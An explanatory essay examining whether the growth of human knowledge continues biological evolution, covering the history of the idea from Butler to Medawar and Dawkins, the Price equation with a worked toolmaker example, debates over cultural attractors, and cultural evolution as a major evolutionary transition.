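# Human Knowledge and Biological Evolution: Does One Continue the Other, and Which Grows Faster?

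## What does the claim say, and where did it come from?

People today collectively know far more than people did ten thousand years ago, though their bodies and brains are much the same. Knowledge grew because each generation learned from the one before it and then added more. Since the 1860s, biologists, philosophers and a few novelists have described this growth as a continuation of biological evolution, and most of them have held that it runs much faster. *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development* quotes a lecture in which the physicist Stephen Hawking took this view.

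Biological evolution is change over generations in the inherited make-up of a population. Mutation supplies new genetic variants, and sexual reproduction recombines them. Selection favours variants whose carriers leave more offspring. Chance also makes some variants more common and others rarer, which biologists call drift. In antibiotic resistance, for example, a drug kills most of the bacteria in an infection, but a few happen to carry a gene that lets them survive. Their descendants take over, so the population becomes resistant even though no single bacterium has learned anything.

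Culture is information that people acquire from one another by imitation, teaching, language or records, together with the practices and artefacts it produces. A child who learns from a parent how to tie a shoelace has acquired a piece of culture. Some other animals also have culture in this minimal sense. The philosopher Chris Buskes (2016) points out in *Light Will Be Thrown*, an overview of research on cultural evolution, that even some fish and insects have local traditions that they learn from one another.

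Other animals mostly seem to lack cumulative culture, in which people keep earlier modifications and build on them until the result is beyond what one person could invent alone. OpenEvo's *Cumulative Culture*, a teaching page from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, uses the pencil as its example. Someone with no inherited knowledge of graphite, glue or saws might not finish one in a lifetime. Researchers compare the process to a ratchet, a wheel that can only turn forward. This slightly overstates how reliably culture accumulates, since the anthropologist Maxime Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, also describes populations that lost useful skills. Derex adds that researchers still don't define cumulative culture consistently. Most look for improvements that build up over generations, while some now think humans are distinctive for their open-endedness, the capacity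 to keep producing new kinds of things.

An inheritance system is any channel that passes information between generations. Children get their eye colour through genes and their first language by listening to the people around them, so genes and learning are both inheritance systems. In *The Future of Man*, a series of radio lectures from 1959, the biologist Peter Medawar defined heredity more precisely as communication in which the instructions include an instruction to pass them on, as in a chain letter. He said that such a system evolves if its instructions also change systematically over time. Genes and human tradition both meet these conditions. The conditions are broad enough that culture evolves almost by definition, and they don't specify how the changes come about.

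### Three claims in one sentence

"Knowledge continues evolution, only faster" sounds like a single claim. It usually contains two, and often a third comes along unannounced.

The process claim is that knowledge evolves by the same kind of process as organisms do. Buskes defends a strong form of it, in which variants arise in both domains, some survive selection, and the survivors pass to the next generation, so information accumulates. The speed claim is that knowledge changes faster than organisms. *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, a review of the history of evolutionary biology, makes this claim about technological development, which it says "far outpaces" biological evolution. The complexity claim is that the products of knowledge become more complex, perhaps more complex than anything alive. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson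 places human beings and their machines on one "continuum of rising complexity" that starts with the origin of the universe. There are several competing measures of complexity, so a claim like this means little until its author picks one.

Skirt lengths show that some of the three claims can hold while others fail. Hemlines can rise and fall within a couple of decades, much faster than any evolutionary change in the human leg, so the speed claim holds. The complexity claim fails, because a recent skirt is not obviously more complex than one from the 1920s, whether one counts the pieces of cloth or the steps in sewing it. The process claim could hold or fail at the same speed of change, depending on how the lengths are chosen. The change looks a good deal like selection if thousands of people copy what they see and some lengths are copied more than others. It looks much less like selection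 if a handful of designers meet and settle next year's length.

The opposite combination also exists, where copying and selection are both available but almost nothing changes. Medawar noticed that toothbrushes had kept the same design for more than a hundred years. Makers copied the design faithfully, and buyers could have rejected it at any time. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others, although writers on the subject have often treated it that way.

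### From Butler's machines to Sagan's libraries

The idea that knowledge accumulates is older than the theory of evolution. Derex traces it back to at least 1714, when the philosopher Bernard Mandeville attributed human achievements more to time and collective effort than to individual genius. Charles Darwin published *Origin of Species* in 1859, and within four years the accumulation of knowledge had been compared to biological evolution.

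Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863. The letter already contains all three claims, though Butler doesn't separate them. He proposed that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. He contrasted the "gigantic strides" of the mechanical world with the slow progress of the living one. And he traced the descent of the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, from the simple lever. He measured none of this, and the letter is at least half a joke, since it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. But Butler made some good observations, such as that a watch is much smaller than the thirteenth-century clocks it descends from, so size would be a poor measure of progress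 in machines.

Two years later Butler changed his mind. In "Lucubratio Ebria", an essay reprinted in the collection *Canterbury Pieces*, he called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures with a future of their own. They are "extra-corporaneous limbs", parts that people add to their bodies from outside. An umbrella is an organ on this view, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. The essay also contains what became the main objection to the process claim. No animal ever reshaped its limbs by forethought, Butler wrote, whereas people invent theirs deliberately. (He also ranked whole peoples by their tools, in openly racist terms.)

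Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, made a more sober argument in an 1864 paper, published between Butler's two pieces. The zoologist Alister Hardy quotes it at length in *The Biological Background*, one of his Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on natural theology. Wallace argued that when the climate cools, other animals must grow thicker fur or die out, while people can put on clothes. He concluded that once people adapted through clothing, weapons and tools, the human body would stay almost unchanged while selection went on improving the mind. Darwin told Wallace that the leading idea was "quite new to me".

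Wallace overstated his case about the body. Buskes gives the standard counterexample: dairy farming began some 8,000 years ago, and the ability of adults to digest milk then spread through the populations that practised it. Wallace's argument also has a gap, because he gave a reason why bodies might come to matter less but identified no second channel of inheritance to take their place. In the passages that Hardy quotes, he describes inherited mental ability accumulating and hardly mentions teaching.

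The German physician Paul Alsberg (1883–1965) reached a similar view of tools. In passages quoted in *Paul Alsberg (1883-1965) et le transfert adaptatif du biologique au technique* (2008), he describes human evolution as taking a new direction, in which tools adapt to the environment so that the body need not. He adds that only the tools then improve, while the body deteriorates until people cannot stay alive without the equipment they have made.

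The second channel is central to the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. His 1938 essay *Social Heredity and Progress* argued that education is a form of biological heredity. Cats and birds train their young, he observed, and it is hard to say when a mother stops producing her offspring and starts teaching it. He also asked readers to imagine losing everything they owe to other people, including science, farming, history and finally language, and to see how much is left. *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947) described the result of this heredity at length. The noosphere is a layer of thinking substance around the Earth, above the layer of living things. Its name dates from the 1920s and comes from the Greek for mind. Within the noosphere, Teilhard wrote, heredity passes mainly through example and education, and libraries, schools and museums serve as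 the memory of the species. His shortest statement of the whole idea is in *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, where he wrote that the evolution of life has not stopped and is "now entering a new phase".

Teilhard had developed the idea of the noosphere with the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who used the word first, and the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. According to *V.I. Vernadsky and the noosphere concept* (Oldfield and Shaw, 2006), Vernadsky's version owed much less to religion than Teilhard's. Vernadsky had spent years showing how living matter changes the chemistry of the Earth's surface. He came to regard scientific thought, acting through organised labour, as a new force of the same kind, comparable in importance to the first green forests. He added to the idea a physical effect that one could in principle look for in the rocks.

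Both men also believed that the process had a direction, which is the weakest part of their work. Oldfield and Shaw cite the historian Georgy Levit's objection that there is little evidence that intelligence and science were bound to evolve. In *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, Vidal (2021) is sympathetic to Teilhard but still rejects his idea of a pull from the future. Vidal's simpler explanation for why human groups grew larger over time is that bigger and better-managed groups outcompeted smaller ones.

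In 1945 the American demographer Alfred Lotka offered a more modest term, "exosomatic", meaning "outside the body". Medawar, in his 1970s essay *Technology and Evolution*, explains that it covers instruments that are not parts of us but work as if they were. A microscope extends the eye and a hammer extends the arm. This is the same idea as Butler's extra limb, in a form that a scientist could use seriously.

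In his 1959 lecture Medawar had already applied the word "exosomatic" to heredity instead of tools. Endosomatic heredity runs through genes, and exosomatic heredity runs through tradition. He illustrated the difference with a jukebox, which plays one of the records already inside it when someone presses a button, and a gramophone, which plays whatever record someone brings to it. Medawar argued that organisms nearly always work like jukeboxes. A changed environment brings out or favours what is already in a population's genes, but cannot write anything new into them. The brain is the great exception, because it takes in instructions from outside. Once brains could also pass those instructions on, a blacksmith could teach his children his trade, though he still could not pass on the strong arms he had developed at work through his genes.

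After carefully setting out the comparison, Medawar insisted that genetic change and cultural change "both are biological evolutions". But he thought their differences were what mattered, and that "almost none" of the lessons one might look for could be drawn from their likenesses. In the later essay he pointed to a difference that Teilhard had missed. Teilhard had credited education with preserving knowledge "infallibly", whereas Medawar thought cultural evolution was quite easy to reverse, because a single break between generations could undo everything it has achieved.

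That essay also takes up the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between the physical world (World 1), the world of mental states (World 2), and a World 3 of theories, arguments and other products of thought. People make the contents of World 3, but these are largely independent of any particular person. A proof in a closed book is still valid, and it may have consequences that its author never noticed. Medawar thought World 3 was the greater part of what human beings inherit. Popper identified what grows in the claim about evolution, which is a stock of knowledge that no one needs to have in mind all at once. This idea also bears on how people can use knowledge they do not understand.

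Two popular books then gave the process claim and the speed claim something close to their modern form. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots, that passes from brain to brain by imitation. This is the strongest form of the process claim, since memes vary and get copied at different rates, and a catchy one can spread whether or not it benefits its carriers. A year later, in *The Dragons of Eden*, the astronomer Carl Sagan compared the information in genes and brains with what people store outside their bodies, in writing and in libraries. He measured it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Earlier writers could only assert that knowledge grows faster. Sagan offered a way to measure the difference, though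 comparing a bit of DNA with a bit of text may not be meaningful.

### Natural history or something new

The dispute is partly about whether to define "evolution" broadly enough to include things like libraries, which is a matter of choice. But people have drawn conclusions from the broader definition. Buskes recalls that Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", saw society as a struggle in which the weak would deservedly perish, and held that governments should not interfere. Eugenics and Nazi race doctrine came later, and after the Second World War it became nearly taboo to explain society in biological terms. Part of the early resistance to the idea comes from this history and has little to do with its scientific merits.

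If human history is part of natural history, then it may have laws that nobody chose. Vernadsky thought it did, and described the remaking of the planet by science as an elementary natural process that does not depend on anyone's will. Medawar disagreed. He held that whatever laws govern social change have "at some time been subject of human decisions", so nobody can excuse a war or a policy by saying that nature requires it.

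An intermediate position is that human history grew out of organic evolution without a break but now works differently. One speaker in the Gifford Lectures warned against using the single word "evolution" for solar systems, species, languages and institutions, as though one process must lie behind them all. The speaker remarked that a staircase is continuous and still has steps. Whether human history does now work differently depends on how new ideas arise and how people copy them.

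## Does knowledge evolve by the same process as organisms?

Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ, that their descendants resemble them, and that some leave more descendants than others because of how they differ. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, call these conditions variation, heritability and fitness differences. None of them requires genes, since offspring could also resemble their parents by learning from them. Darwin did not know about genes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that his argument needs only some reason why offspring resemble their parents.

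Plenty of culture meets all three conditions. Arrowhead makers produce different shapes, novices learn shapes from them, and some makers attract more novices than others. But this only shows that selection could act on arrowheads. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, describe two groups of prehistoric arrowheads from North America. Those from Nevada come in a few uniform types, which the archaeologists Bettinger and Eerkens attribute to hunters copying whoever was most successful or prestigious. Those from California vary without forming types, and the explanation is that each maker adjusted the design by trial and error. A later laboratory experiment produced both patterns under certain conditions. Copying the best hunter is a form of selection, but adjusting a design by trial and error is not, even if the Californian makers also met all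 three conditions.

### Where culture departs from genes

The most important difference between cultural and genetic evolution, which Samuel Butler noticed in 1865, is that people invent on purpose. Mutations arise without regard to what would help the organism, whereas a fisherman who wants to catch a different fish can picture how a larger hook would behave before making one. In what researchers call guided variation, people try to improve what they have learned before others learn it from them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built some of the first mathematical models of cultural evolution in the 1980s, showed that if everyone changes a practice in the same direction, the whole population soon converges on the same form. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that this model involves nothing like selection. It is closer to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held before Darwin that organisms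 change to meet their needs and pass the changes on to their offspring. Guided variation also makes culture change much faster.

People also learn from peers and strangers. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, distinguishes vertical transmission (from parents), oblique transmission (from other members of the parents' generation) and horizontal transmission (from people of one's own generation). Horizontal transmission makes culture change faster, since nobody has to wait for children to grow up. It only partly sets culture apart from biology, because microbes have passed genes to their neighbours for billions of years, as Smith, Gabora and Gardner-O'Kearney (2018) note in *The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis Facilitates Evolutionary Models of Culture Change*. But learning from outside the family allows a practice to spread even if the people who follow it have few children, so "fitness"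 means something different for a habit than for a gene. The psychologist Daniel Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, gives the example of modern careers. If people imitate those who put work before family, small families can spread even though they reduce the number of descendants.

Another difference is that ideas can have many parents. A child has two genetic parents, who contribute almost equally, whereas a new song may draw on hundreds of earlier songs, as well as films and street noise. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith on such cases: "if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all". In conversation, influence also runs both ways. One person suggests a theory, a second drafts a paper on it, the first reads the draft and sees that the theory needs revision, and the second changes the next talk accordingly. Neither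 person's version is simply the ancestor of the other's. This mixing of lineages probably speeds up invention, because it brings together ideas that arose separately. But it badly weakens the comparison with organisms, because nobody can count descendants without identifiable ancestors.

Choosing whom or what to copy makes cultural evolution more like biological evolution. People copy the prestigious, go along with the majority, or prefer certain kinds of content, such as gossip about social relationships. These biases make some variants more common without altering them, as natural selection does with genes. Mesoudi compares the enormous mansions that prestige can produce to peacocks' tails. Copying successful people can speed up cultural evolution by spreading a good technique quickly, whereas conformity works against anything new, because new things start out rare.

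Storing knowledge outside the body speeds its growth mainly by preventing loss and by letting one author reach any number of readers, including some not yet born. Genes are an unusual way to store information because DNA helps build the body that will copy it. Gabora (2013), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, notes that musical scores and city plans, by contrast, contain instructions, but not instructions for making more scores or plans.

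### Ten toolmakers

How much do these differences matter? Around 1970 George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, found an equation that helps to answer this. In words, the change in a population's average from one generation to the next has two parts. One arises because some individuals leave more descendants than others. The other arises because descendants differ from the individuals they descend from. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it like this:

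$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait of individual $i$, such as the length of the blade a toolmaker makes. The population average is $\bar{z}$, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is its change over one generation. The fitness $w_i$ is the number of descendants $i$ leaves divided by the average number, so fitness always averages 1. A toolmaker's descendants are apprentices. $\Delta z_i$ is the average trait of $i$'s descendants minus $z_i$. E is the average over all parents. Cov, the covariance, is the average of $w_i z_i$ minus the product of the averages of $w_i$ and $z_i$. It is positive when individuals with a larger trait tend to leave more descendants. The covariance is the selection term, and $\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$ is the transmission term.

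Suppose that there are ten toolmakers. Five make blades 10 cm long and five make blades 12 cm long, so the average is 11 cm. Ten apprentices arrive, and each learns from one maker. Two of the long-blade makers take on two apprentices each and the other three take on one each, which makes seven. Three of the short-blade makers take on one each, and two get none. Every apprentice then makes a blade 1 cm longer than the teacher's, having noticed that longer blades cut better. The selection term is

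$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) = \frac{7 \times 12 + 3 \times 10}{10} - 1 \times 11 = 0.4$$

and the transmission term is 1, because every apprentice added 1 cm and the two makers without apprentices count for nothing. The average should therefore rise by 1.4 cm. It does: seven apprentices now make 13 cm blades and three make 11 cm blades, which averages 12.4.

If we replace the toolmakers with ten birds that reproduce asexually (to keep the sums the same) and the blades with beaks, mutation lengthens some beaks and shortens others, so on average the offspring match their parents. The transmission term is about zero, and the change is 0.4. According to Nettle, the transmission term is usually about zero in genetics because cells copy DNA faithfully, the two versions of a gene normally have an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm, and mutations are random with respect to function. There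 are exceptions, but a biologist who sees a well-designed wing can normally infer that selection shaped it.

Culture can also change in a consistent direction without selection. If all ten makers produced 12 cm blades, the covariance term would be zero however unevenly the apprentices distributed themselves, because there would be no variation to select from. The apprentices could still add their centimetre.

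Nettle illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which every learner takes five singers as models. The songs vary in how unpredictable they are, and predictable songs are easier to learn. In the first version, simple singers attract more learners, who copy them accurately on average, so selection makes the songs simpler. In the second, learners pick their models at random, but the songs get simpler because learners forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, the most elaborate singers have the most prestige and attract the most learners, so selection favors elaborate songs, but learners simplify so much that the songs still become simpler. The three graphs look almost identical, so someone who saw only the history of the songs could easily credit selection every time, although it made the songs simpler only in the first version.

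Some critics find the equation empty. Gardner reports their comparison with the footballer who plans to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". The equation does predict nothing about the next generation, because it only rearranges what one already knows about this one, but the rearrangement is useful because it shows what one would have to measure. The harder problem with culture is getting the numbers, since people influenced by an argument are harder to count than apprentices. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which applies the equation to institutions in a model, acknowledges that researchers define cultural fitness in many conflicting ways. The division between the equation's selection and transmission terms is also partly a convention. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the biologist Steven Frank discusses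 another version, whose transmission term gives equal weight to everybody, including individuals who leave no descendants.

### Campbell and the problem of foresight

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought, like every other way of gaining knowledge, works by blind variation and selective retention. *Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, a page from the systems-science society ISSS, explains that "blind" means the source of the variation is unrelated to whatever later favours keeping one variant over another, so the variation need not be random. On this view, a scientist tries out ideas, most of them fail, and those that survive become knowledge.

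The obvious objection is that people don't try things at random. An engineer designing a bridge rules out nearly every possible shape before drawing one. Campbell's answer, which *The Principle of Blind Variation* restates, is that the engineer's expectations are themselves knowledge, gained from earlier trials whose successes somebody remembered. On this view, all foresight ultimately rests on trials whose results nobody could foresee.

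Campbell's answer may well be right about where foresight came from, but a Darwinian origin does not make guided variation a Darwinian process today. Even if the apprentices lengthen their blades because of what earlier toolmakers found out by blind trial, they do so on purpose, so the change still falls in the transmission term.

More than fifty years of argument have not settled the matter. Simonton, who is sympathetic to Campbell, suspects in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013) that neither side defined "blindness" or "creativity" properly. He proposes describing each idea by how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it proved, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Blindness then ranges from hardly any in a routine calculation to a lot in a wild guess that happens to work. This seems an improvement, though it turns Campbell's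 general law into a question about particular ideas.

The psychologist Liane Gabora (2013) raised a different objection in an article on Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Natural selection acts on variants that exist side by side. Picasso drew his sketches one after another, and each one changed what he wanted from the next, so he never had a generation of sketches to select from. This is a strong point about how one artist thinks, but it doesn't address what happens later, when finished paintings or theories exist side by side and other people take up some and ignore the rest.

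### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues object more generally that cultural transmission is mostly not copying. When a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student taking notes will probably write it correctly. If students merely copied, they would pass the mistake on. Nobody retells *Cinderella* word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother recur. Sperber argues that the story survives because people who reconstruct it from memory tend to do so in similar ways. He calls the forms on which these reconstructions converge "cultural attractors."

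In a numerical example from Claidière and colleagues, English speakers have borrowed the Latin word "data", and all but about one in a thousand pronounce it "dar-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads on average to five more uses of the same one. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". After 40 rounds, 86% of uses are "day-ta", even though each "dar-ta" has nine descendants and each "day-ta" only 5.1. In Price's terms, selection favours "dar-ta" throughout, but its share falls because so many of its descendants are "day-ta".

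Boyd, Richerson and their colleague Joseph Henrich accept that people copy badly, but they deny that selection needs individuals to copy well. A learner can observe several people and average out their quirks, or many learners can choose the same person to copy. Either way, the population may preserve a practice that no single act of learning preserves. The practice does not have to come in discrete units either, since the Price equation worked on blade length, which varies continuously.

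Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, also replied to the argument about attractors with a model, in which attractors determine the possible views and selection determines which one spreads. In their example, people explain the moon either as a being with intentions or as a large rock, and anyone with a mixed view drifts towards one of these two attractors. If others are slightly more likely to learn from people who hold the rock view, the whole population ends up holding it, however strongly the other attractor pulls, as long as someone starts close enough to the rock view.

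Nicolas Claidière and Sperber objected that the model is biased because it assumes that the view people prefer to copy is also an attractor. If the society most admires a mixed theory instead, the population will not settle on it, because learners keep drifting away from it. The population ends up at whichever attractor lies on the same side as the mixed theory. They added that real attractors pull only with some probability, and once the model allows for this, the strengths of attraction and selection both affect the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this version more convincing than the original, and it seems to be. But changing the assumptions can make either model give either answer, so experiments have to settle the question.

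The experiments show that change during transmission and selection can each work without the other. Xu and colleagues had people learn invented words for shades of colour, tested them, and taught their answers to the next person, along chains of 13 people. The words were paired with colours at random to begin with, but drifted towards the colour categories of real languages. Since every person had exactly one successor, there was no selection. Eriksson and Coultas compared the two processes directly, using stories that varied in how disgusting they were. In one experiment people retold the stories, and in another they could only choose which to read and pass on unaltered. Disgusting material did better in both. Acerbi and Mesoudi think that selection had the larger effect, because the mild material vanished completely only when people were choosing. Nettle, looking mainly at chains like those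 of Xu and colleagues, suspects that change during transmission matters more. But those chains exclude selection by design, so they can't show how much of real culture such change explains.

According to *What are cultural attractors?*, the consensus is that a full account of culture needs both copying and reconstruction. Acerbi and Mesoudi go further and say that no real conflict remains, since what Sperber calls attraction is what Boyd and Richerson had already modelled as guided variation. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, disagrees. He argues that culture spreads chiefly through means such as argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, whose function may not be to copy faithfully.

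The distinction between attraction and guided variation is also important for knowledge. *Culture without copying or selection* points out that changes that make versions converge need not be improvements. A rumour can get more disgusting with each telling without becoming more accurate, whereas a toolmaker who lengthens a blade because it cuts better has improved it. Both changes go into the transmission term, but only the toolmaker's adds to what people know. Mesoudi suggests that attraction probably explains why unrelated cultures resemble one another, for example in their colour words, while faithful preservation and selection explain how culture keeps accumulating. That division seems plausible, but it leaves out deliberate improvement, which must account for much of the accumulation in science and engineering.

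### Rejecting the analogy

Other critics think the comparison goes wrong from the start. In 1999 the historian Joseph Fracchia and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued against the idea of cultural evolution. *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recalls that they doubted whether something like "the idea of monotheism" could be called a cultural unit without assuming what needs to be argued for. The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* that evolutionary theory can combine general explanations with explanations of particular histories, for cultures just as for species. Fracchia and Lewontin answered that he had given them no reason to change their minds.

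The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Smith and colleagues quote, replies more directly that every science describes its subject by picking out some features and leaving out the rest, so critics need to show what is wrong with a particular choice. It is hard to see what would be wrong with describing blades by their length, but the critics have a case about monotheism, because the count of how often the idea has spread depends on whether two religions are judged to share one idea or have two.

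Gabora argues that culture evolves, but not by natural selection. She starts with Darwin's puzzle of how species can accumulate change when each animal's scars and skills die with it. Natural selection solves this puzzle because organisms carry a code that the body both follows to build itself and copies, without interpreting it, for its offspring. What happens to the body doesn't change the code. An animal can learn many things in a day, while inherited change has to wait for the next generation, so if the daily changes also passed to offspring, they would swamp the slower ones on which selection acts. Culture has no such barrier, since once somebody had put a handle on a cup, later cups could have handles.

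Gabora proposes that culture evolves through communal exchange instead of selection. Some researchers on the origin of life think that the earliest living things had no self-copying code and evolved through a more haphazard exchange with one another, and that natural selection emerged from this later. Gabora thinks culture still evolves by the earlier process. In *How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024), the counterpart of an early living thing is a person's worldview, a web of beliefs, memories and habits. It reorganises itself as new ideas come in, and whatever the person then says or makes can change other people's worldviews. On this account, culture is not Darwinian but still meets Gabora's definition of evolution, because it changes in a cumulative, adaptive and open-ended way.

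Buskes (2013) replies that neither guided variation nor the inheritance of acquired changes stops cultural evolution from being essentially Darwinian. This is too quick, since guided variation contributed more than twice as much as selection to the change in the toolmakers' case. But Gabora overstates the case in the other direction. The terms of the Price equation are added together, so a large transmission term does not remove the selection term, which was still 0.4 cm for the toolmakers. Gabora also says that selectionist models must treat people as passive imitators, but Boyd and Richerson's models have included guided variation since 1985. Gabora's own computer simulation also includes a form of selection, since its artificial agents either modify an action they already know or learn a fitter one from a neighbour.

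Gabora acknowledges that the contrast with biology is not absolute either. Genes sometimes cross between lineages, though far less often than ideas do. Bacteria exchange so many genes that when researchers sequenced three strains of *E. coli*, fewer than 40% of the genes were common to all three.

### What is left of "continuation"

Whether knowledge "continues" evolution by the same process depends first on how broadly "process" is defined. Claidière and colleagues describe four frameworks, each narrower than the one before. The broadest treats culture as a population of items whose frequencies change. The second adds that today's frequencies depend largely on yesterday's. The third adds selection, and the fourth requires selection among exact copies, as with genes. Knowledge fits the two broadest frameworks fairly easily, but so would many things that nobody calls a continuation of life.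 The claim becomes more interesting when it involves selection, and whether knowledge fits then varies from case to case.

Nettle argued in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) that cultural cases vary in how closely they approximate the genetic one. The sounds of a native language come fairly close, since children pick them up early, without debate, and seldom change them much afterwards. A scientific theory that two people work out by correcting each other's drafts is much less similar, even though the journal that publishes it will print thousands of identical copies. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, therefore builds hybrid explanations, which use selection for some parts of a cultural adaptation and attraction for others. This approach seems right for knowledge, with deliberate improvement given a larger role than it has in most accounts of folk tales.

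Knowledge can also continue biological evolution without evolving by the same process. People remember, distort and improve what they learn with minds that natural selection built. Nettle observes that when these habits of mind steer culture towards practices that help people survive, the benefit comes from earlier genetic selection, not from cultural evolution. Knowledge then continues evolution in the sense that evolution produced the creatures who make it and still influences what they find easy to learn. Some biologists go further and call culture a major evolutionary transition, which would make it a continuation precisely because it changed how life stores and passes on information.

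Much of the reason to expect knowledge to grow faster than organisms evolve is that people improve things on purpose and borrow from anyone they like. Those same features make knowledge a poor fit for natural selection. If knowledge grows faster because people can think ahead, that is also a reason to doubt that it evolves by the same process.

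## Is culture a new stage of human evolution?

A major evolutionary transition is a change in how life stores and passes on information, or in what counts as an individual. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea in 1995 to explain why some lineages had become more complex. According to *Early evolution without a tree of life*, their original list had eight transitions. The first was from replicating molecules to groups of them inside compartments. Then came chromosomes, DNA and proteins, cells with a nucleus, sex, many-celled bodies, colonies, and finally human societies.

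Many-celled bodies show both kinds of change. Their ancestors were single cells that reproduced on their own, whereas a liver cell reproduces only as part of a body. Bodies also needed a new inheritance system. Liver cells and skin cells carry the same DNA, so something else has to keep a liver cell's descendants liver cells.

Human societies are on the list of major evolutionary transitions because of language. An inheritance system has limited heredity if it can pass on only a few types, as a small set of alarm calls would, and unlimited heredity if the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that will ever live. Language has unlimited heredity, and Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, credits it with making open-ended cumulative culture possible.

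People still have children as individuals, however, so critics objected that human society fails half of the definition, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts. Many biologists now study only "evolutionary transitions in individuality", in which formerly independent units become parts of a new unit of selection. This narrower approach drops both sex and language from the list, according to *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*. It makes the theory tidier, though Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had never claimed that every transition had every feature.

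Szathmáry shortened the list to seven in 2015. He removed sex, partly because mating pairs don't give birth to mating pairs, and added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis and descend from free-living bacteria. Societies with language stayed last on the list. Szathmáry pointed out that people cooperate with non-relatives and negotiate who does what, and that grandmothers, who no longer reproduce, help to raise their grandchildren. But he thought human groups were "too transitory" for a major transition in a purely biological sense. He concluded that a human society isn't a new individual as a beehive is, but that culture is "where the main action is going on".

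### Waring and Wood's argument

Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, both at the University of Maine, think that the two halves of the definition belong together in humans. They think culture is replacing genes as the main human inheritance system, and that this is gradually turning groups into the individuals that matter for evolution. They reviewed the evidence in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021) and added a model in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, the preprint of a paper that *BioScience* published in 2025.

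The argument starts from speed. Waring and Wood use a version of the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how far a trait will shift:

$$\Delta Z = \frac{h^2 S}{G}$$

Here $\Delta Z$ is the change in the average trait per unit of time. The selection differential $S$ is the difference between the average for those who become parents and that for the whole population. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the variation that is inherited, and $G$ is the generation time. If the parents average 2 cm above the population and $h^2$ is 0.5, the next generation's average will be 1 cm higher than the old one. With a generation time of 25 years, that is 0.04 cm a year. If people passed on a cultural trait a year after learning it, the same $S$ and $h^2$ would change it by 1 cm a year.

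Cultural generations, the time between learning something and passing it on, range from seconds to decades. The other two quantities are less certain. Learners can pick the best models, which raises $S$, but they often combine several models, which lowers it. Teachers can correct mistakes, which raises $h^2$. Waring and Wood give reasons to expect high values but no measurements of either. They also compare a cultural mutation rate of 11%, from research on social networks, with a human genetic rate of about half a mutation per billion DNA letters per year, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Their better evidence for speed comes from other researchers, such as the archaeologist Charles Perreault, who compared rates of change in tools and in animal bodies.

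The equation also covers only selection, so for the ten toolmakers it would give a change of 0.4 cm per generation and leave out the 1 cm that apprentices added on purpose.

In gene-culture coevolution, cultural practices alter selection on genes, and genes alter what culture can do. Genes once limited culture. Early stone tools stayed much the same for nearly two million years, and archaeologists suspect that the toolmakers' inherited abilities kept them from improving the tools. Later, culture began to change genes. Theoretical models suggest that human brains tripled in size because larger brains could store more useful cultural information.

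Waring and Wood argue that culture has recently begun to solve problems before genes can respond, which they call cultural pre-emption. A caesarean section saves a mother and baby who might have died in a difficult birth. It also relaxes selection against whatever made the birth difficult, so a daughter born this way is slightly more likely to need the operation herself. With wisdom teeth, culture has both caused the problem and solved it, too quickly for genes to respond. Dental hygiene lets people keep their other teeth, which leaves no room for the last molars, so dentists take them out. In 1992 the biologist Kevin Laland used a model to show that sufficiently fast cultural evolution could slow genetic evolution in this way.

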